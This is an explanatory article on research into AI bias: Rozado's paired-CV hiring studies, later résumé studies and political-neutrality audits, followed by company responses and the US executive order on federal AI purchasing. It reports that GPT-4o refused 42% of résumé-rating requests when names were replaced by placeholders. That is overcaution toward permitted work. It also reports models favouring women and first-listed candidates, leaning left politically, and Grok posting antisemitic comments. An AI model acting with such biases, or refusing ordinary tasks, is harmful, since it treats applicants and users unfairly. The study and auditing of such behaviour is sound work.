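| First showing | Emma | James |
| Second showing | James | Emma |

If a model picks CV 1 both times, it has chosen Emma once and James once, so the pair adds nothing to the gender gap, whether the model preferred CV 1 for its content or its place in the prompt. If the model picks Emma both times, it has chosen each CV once and each position once, so only the name can explain both choices.

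If a model keeps choosing CV 1, a single pair isn't enough to determine whether it is responding to the CV's content or its position. Rozado measured positional bias across thousands of pairs. Because he drew the CVs at random, the better one should come first about half the time.

Over 30,690 valid decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. A pair in which each name wins once counts as 50% for women, so 56.9% means the woman won both showings in about 14 more pairs per 100 than the man did. The same calculation for position gives 27, so by this measure the order of the CVs mattered about twice as much as the gender of the names.

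All 22 models favored women to a statistically significant degree. Women were also favored in every profession, although the gap for carpenters could have been due to chance. Their advantage tended to be larger in professions that employ more women, which is odd if the models were correcting an imbalance. Twenty-one models preferred the candidate listed first, and one, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, preferred the candidate listed second.

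When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, the women's share rose to 58.9%. In a separate experiment, he put pronouns after only one of the two names, and the models chose that candidate 53.0% of the time.

He also replaced the names, calling every man "Candidate A" and every woman "Candidate B". The models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, but the difference disappeared once he alternated the labels between men and women, so they had been reacting to the letter rather than favoring men. Rozado says the equal result was a check on the method, because the prompts no longer contained anything meant to reveal the candidates' gender.

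When the models rated each CV by itself from 1 to 10, women scored negligibly higher overall, and no single model showed a significant gap. This is consistent with the larger gap in the paired choices, because a tiny preference barely changes the ratings of two CVs that both deserve an 8 but can decide which one is chosen. The preference therefore matters more when an employer uses a model to choose between similar finalists than when it scores applicants separately.

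### Decisions beyond hiring

The gap also appeared outside hiring. Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a Manhattan Institute report from January 2026, used the same swap with 20 models and 24 kinds of decision. Half the decisions were favorable to the person chosen, such as a promotion, a mortgage or asylum, and half were unfavorable, such as a layoff, an eviction or deportation.

| | Hiring study | Favorable decisions | Unfavorable decisions |
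|---|---|---|---|
| Woman chosen | 56.9% | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| First-listed candidate chosen | 63.5% | 57.2% | Little or no order effect |

The gap for favorable decisions was significant in every scenario except emergency treatment and an organ transplant. It shrank to 54.1% when Rozado removed the line stating gender and left the names. Among the unfavorable decisions, the gap was significant only in the scenario about a conflict in a relationship, where the models were more likely to blame the man.

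The models mostly didn't protect women from layoffs and evictions, although a general preference for women should have had that effect. The order effect also faded in the unfavorable scenarios. Perhaps an incident report or a police report usually gives the model a clearer reason to choose one person, leaving fewer close decisions that a name or position could tip. This is a guess that the study doesn't test.

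For favorable decisions, the models chose white candidates slightly less often than Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates. Rozado describes the effect as extremely small, and it disappeared when he removed the line stating ethnicity. He found no significant differences between ethnic groups for unfavorable decisions.

### Whether the results hold up

AI models wrote all the documents in both studies. This can't have created the gender gap, since each document appeared under both a man's and a woman's name. But it may have made the gap larger, because AI-written CVs for the same job tend to be closer in strength than real applicants are. Rozado acknowledges this and argues that finalists for a job are often closely matched too. He describes most of his effects as very small to moderate. Even a preference of this size could add up if many employers used the same few models.

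Other teams have since found a preference for women in some tasks. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used 60 real, anonymized résumés, which a model had converted to the standard Japanese format. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each résumé under men's and women's names. The women's versions scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, though Llama 3.3's gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The résumés described real careers and the models rated them one at a time, so the preference doesn't depend on invented CVs or a forced choice between two people.

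Telling the models to ignore names and gender made no significant difference. Removing the names nearly eliminated the gap, as expected, because the two versions were then identical. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests when a placeholder replaced the name. Removing names may work less well in practice, since a real CV can also reveal gender through a club, school or hobby.

The direction can also reverse when the model is given a different task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of that gap came from deliberate differences in wording, such as calling a man a "technical lead" and the matching woman a "people manager". When the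 wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior HR expert.

Rozado's ethnicity result looks less secure than his gender result. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which adding realistic context to the hiring prompts produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates. They also cite a study in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. A model that shows almost no ethnic gap in Rozado's short prompts could still show one in an employer's longer prompt, and it isn't clear which group would benefit.

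## Political neutrality as a goal, and how companies and governments responded

Rozado wants AI systems to be accurate about facts and neutral about values. In his January 2025 report, he wrote that they should avoid taking sides on "lawful normative issues" that divide people along party lines. Normative issues concern what people should do or value, such as whether abortion should be legal. He doesn't explain what "lawful" excludes, and it may not exclude much, since Americans can legally hold almost any opinion.

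Rozado's reasons for favoring neutrality mostly concern society as a whole. He thinks that if the popular chatbots all lean the same way, public debate could lose some of the variety of opinion that hard problems require. People might also divide into those who treat AI as an authority and those who see it as a tool of manipulation. He also expected models to become agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, so bias would affect their actions as well as their writing.

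Rozado also sees a problem with giving each political camp its own chatbot. He predicted that cheaper fine-tuning, which he had demonstrated with RightWingGPT, would let people build models for particular ideologies or religions. Users might then choose the ones that agreed with them and end up in echo chambers. Mowshowitz (2024), in *How Chatbots became Political*, shares this worry and adds that YouTube and Facebook have already learned that unchallenging content is good for business.

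These are predictions, and Rozado's audits measure what models write, not how it affects readers. Other research partly supports the predictions. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* cites findings that AI-generated messages can change people's attitudes toward gun control and climate action, but this doesn't show that AI can make a whole society think alike.

Most of Rozado's proposals would give the public more information. Developers would disclose their training data and design choices and publish a measure of each model's biases. They would also fund interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its outputs. Regulators would act against advertising that claims impartiality without evidence, and governments would set standards for transparency and bias in the AI they buy. He also wants developers to have enforceable duties to the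 people affected by medical, financial and legal advice from their models.

Rozado also calls for independent organizations to monitor models continuously, because he doesn't want to rely on developers to police themselves. Metaxa and Engler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise call monitoring essential to giving the public a say in how AI affects politics.

### Bias or accuracy?

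A left-leaning score is evidence of bias only if an accurate and fair-minded model would have scored differently. After the *Washington Post*'s 2026 test, the journalist Matthew Yglesias joked that the world's most advanced technology has progressive views and conservatives' only takeaway is to get mad. Racket News' *Humans, Unite* objected that the joke treats a chatbot's output as a considered judgment about which policies are better. Neither Yglesias nor Racket News addresses the individual questions, and left-leaning answers can be defended as accurate on only some of them.

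Musk complained, in a post quoted by India TV (2023), about the Political Compass proposition that first-generation immigrants "can never be fully integrated within their new country". The meaning of full integration is debatable, but "never" makes this close to a factual claim, which one well-integrated immigrant is enough to refute. A model that disagrees is probably just giving an accurate answer, even if that answer moves its score away from the right.

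Brookings' *The politics of AI* includes an example of a question that facts can inform but can't settle. In April 2023, Brookings researchers told ChatGPT to consider only facts and answer "Support" or "Not support". It supported the statement "Access to abortion should be a woman's right" and rejected the opposite statement. ChatGPT could have answered "Not support" to both, as it did when asked whether a universal basic income would be good policy and whether it would be bad policy.

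Many test items mix factual questions with value judgments. For example, ChatGPT supported the statement that undocumented immigrants benefit American society. Economists can estimate the taxes these immigrants pay and the services they use, but judging whether society benefits also requires deciding how to weigh some people's gains against others' losses.

Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to recognize truth would give it a political lean. They trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to prefer true statements to false ones. The reward models tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. The lean was strong on climate, which fits the idea that it comes from accuracy, but it was also strong on labor unions, where the disagreement is more about values. The team couldn't rule out that the collections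 of statements labeled true were themselves slanted.

A left-of-center answer can also be one that most people share, as with the *Post*'s question about conquering territory for resources. Such an answer is still a value judgment, but Rozado asks for neutrality only on issues that split people along party lines, so a model could answer that question by his standard.

Rozado accepts part of the accuracy objection. In Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a funding proposal that also lists the psychologist Philip Tetlock, he writes that neutrality between two views is not the same as accuracy when one of them is simply wrong. He proposes two separate scores. Viewpoint preference (VP) is how much a model favors one side. Epistemic integrity (EI) is how well it handles evidence, including whether it recalls facts correctly and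 holds both sides to the same standard. Ideological bias (IB) combines them:

IB = VP × (1 − EI)

A model with a viewpoint preference of 0.6 and an epistemic integrity of 0.75 would have a bias of 0.6 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.15. If its epistemic integrity were 1, the maximum, its bias would be zero no matter how strongly it favored one side.

This formula works for factual questions, where a good model should favor the side with better evidence, but it works badly for questions of values. A model could know every relevant fact about abortion, describe both positions well, and still urge users to support abortion rights. That model would count as unbiased under the formula, but by the standard in Rozado's 2025 report it should stay neutral.

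His "turnabout tests" answer the objection better. The tester shows a model matched pieces of evidence that differ only in their politics. For example, a model might rate a study that finds a gun law reduced homicides, then rate a study with the same design but the opposite finding. If the first gets a higher rating, the study's design can't be the reason.

In a 2026 update to the proposal, Rozado reported results for 30 models. When tasks changed only the politics of a person, such as someone who wrote a mathematical proof, the models modestly favored the left, and more capable models did so less. The left-leaning gaps were larger in tasks where the evidence itself was political, such as data on whether a policy had worked, and more capable models showed no comparable improvement there. Telling models to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the measured bias but didn't eliminate it.

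This is better evidence of bias than a quiz score, but it isn't conclusive. A careful reader can reasonably be more skeptical of a finding that contradicts many earlier studies, even if the study behind it is just as well designed, and that could explain some of the gap on political evidence. Rozado plans to give the same tasks to people, which would show whether the models are any less consistent than humans.

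### Whose center counts

Rozado writes that his 2025 study takes "mostly an American standpoint" and may not apply elsewhere. Two of its four measures are built around the US Congress and US policy. Brookings found that ChatGPT supported single-payer health care, in which the government pays for everyone's treatment. That is a left-wing position in the United States, but the main conservative parties in Canada and Britain have long accepted publicly funded care, so a chatbot that gives the same answer everywhere can't be at the center of every country's politics.

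Brookings calls an unbiased chatbot "an impossible goal" because a statement that seems neutral to one person can seem biased to another. The Stanford brief is more practical and recommends research on ways to approximate neutrality.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Berkeley research center CHAI, offers one such approximation. It defines a neutral answer as one that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, with that percentage as high as possible. Researchers could measure this with a survey, without having to locate the political center.

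The equality condition can have odd results, though. Suppose 60% of each side approves of one answer, while 65% of conservatives and 90% of liberals approve of another. Read strictly, the definition favors the first answer, although the second has more support on both sides. Someone also has to decide which sides to survey, and the choice is much less obvious in a country with six parties than in the United States.

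### What the companies did

OpenAI addressed complaints about ChatGPT in a February 2023 statement, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* The company said its guidelines required human reviewers not to favor any political group, and it called any bias that emerged anyway a bug. It also planned to let users customize ChatGPT's behavior. Customization could reduce complaints about a single built-in viewpoint, but it is a step toward the personalized chatbots that worry Rozado.

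xAI gave the clearest response to Rozado himself. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) reported that in December 2023 he posted a chart placing Grok and ChatGPT in similar left-libertarian positions. Musk replied that the chart "exaggerates the situation" but that xAI was acting to move Grok "closer to politically neutral", according to DT Next's *Musk to make 'Grok' more politically neutral*. Rozado agreed that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did, according to a news report reposted on a blog as *David Rozado* (2023). He also said that an xAI employee, Igor Babuschkin, had contacted him within minutes to ask about his methods.

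Musk's later efforts with Grok show how hard it is to correct a political lean without overshooting. The Decoder reports that the rightward shift the *New York Times* found in Grok's answers in 2025 followed instructions such as "be politically incorrect". Czopek (2025) reported for PolitiFact that Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler after xAI added such an instruction over the July 4 weekend. A business version called "Unprompted Grok" gave more neutral answers. A company's instructions are therefore another possible source of political lean, separate from pretraining and fine-tuning, and the company can change them quickly.

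In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it depicted people of color in Nazi uniforms when users asked for historical German soldiers. Google had designed the image generator to show a diverse range of people. Mowshowitz discussed the episode alongside Rozado's study of 24 models and saw both as signs that developers couldn't steer their models' politics precisely. The connection is fairly loose, since Rozado's quizzes tested text and couldn't have detected the problem with Gemini's images.

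When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training text available on the internet. Rozado's experiments only partly support this explanation, since the base models he tested leaned less to the left than the conversational ones.

OpenAI published its own test, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, in October 2025. As Röttger and colleagues had, OpenAI criticized multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass for covering little of what people ask. It instead wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wordings that ranged from liberal to conservative, and had a model grade the replies for problems such as personal political opinions and one-sided coverage. Emotionally charged liberal prompts produced the most bias.

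OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed signs of political bias. But most of those responses aren't about politics, so a model could be biased in a large share of its political answers and still have a tiny rate overall.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checks whether it handles them equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and ahead of GPT-5 at 89%. This format is closer to ordinary use than a quiz, but it can miss some leanings, because a model could help both sides equally and still favor one when a user asks an open question. In both tests, the company that sells the model chose the questions and the grader. Rozado wanted independent monitors to supplement such company-run tests.

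OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules are now fairly close to Rozado's position. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, OpenAI told models to describe significant views fairly and to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Neither rule settles which questions count as contested.

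### The US order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. At an AI summit in Washington, he said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025). The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market (Federal Register, 2025).

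The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

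Because this part of the rule covers only what developers do "intentionally," Rozado's scores alone couldn't show that a developer had broken it. He found no evidence that companies had added the lean on purpose, as The Decoder noted when it discussed his study alongside the planned order. Rozado also criticizes the order for demanding both neutrality and truth without specifying how to measure them or what to do when they conflict.

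The R Street Institute, a think tank, similarly argued that neutrality is a worthy aim but doesn't translate into policies that officials can easily enforce. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote to AI companies to oppose the order. He argued that social media platforms penalize conservatives more often because conservatives share more misinformation, which is the accuracy objection applied to moderation. He also cited Grok's statement that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, but that statement is no stronger as evidence than ChatGPT's denials of bias.

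Rozado had recommended procurement standards six months before the order, and his publisher, the Manhattan Institute, had promoted the report in *New Report Highlights Political Bias in AI Amid Historic Trump Administration Investment* (2025). Christopher Rufo, a senior fellow at the institute, says he helped "identify DEI ideologies" in the rules that govern AI systems, according to The American Bazaar. None of this shows that Rozado's research led to the order, or that Rufo or any official used it.

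The order's examples are incidents rather than test scores. In one, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, and in another, a model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people.

In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) cites only government documents in its footnotes. It repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts, but OMB sets no passing score. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

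OMB's approach resembles Rozado's proposals for disclosure and procurement but leaves out the independent monitoring he proposed. Hickok (2026) criticized OMB for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must change only where "practicable".

Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that included the "unbiased AI principles". Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to parts of the draft, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

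The version GSA issued in the fall of 2026 mostly drops that term, along with the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. But the government can run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Sellers have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias.

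The Pentagon kept the original language. On October 20, 2026, its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, reminded buyers that the White House directives were mandatory and gave them templates for enforcing the principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Buyers can adapt the templates to the risks of each purchase, so even within the Pentagon two sellers may have to provide different evidence that their models are neutral.
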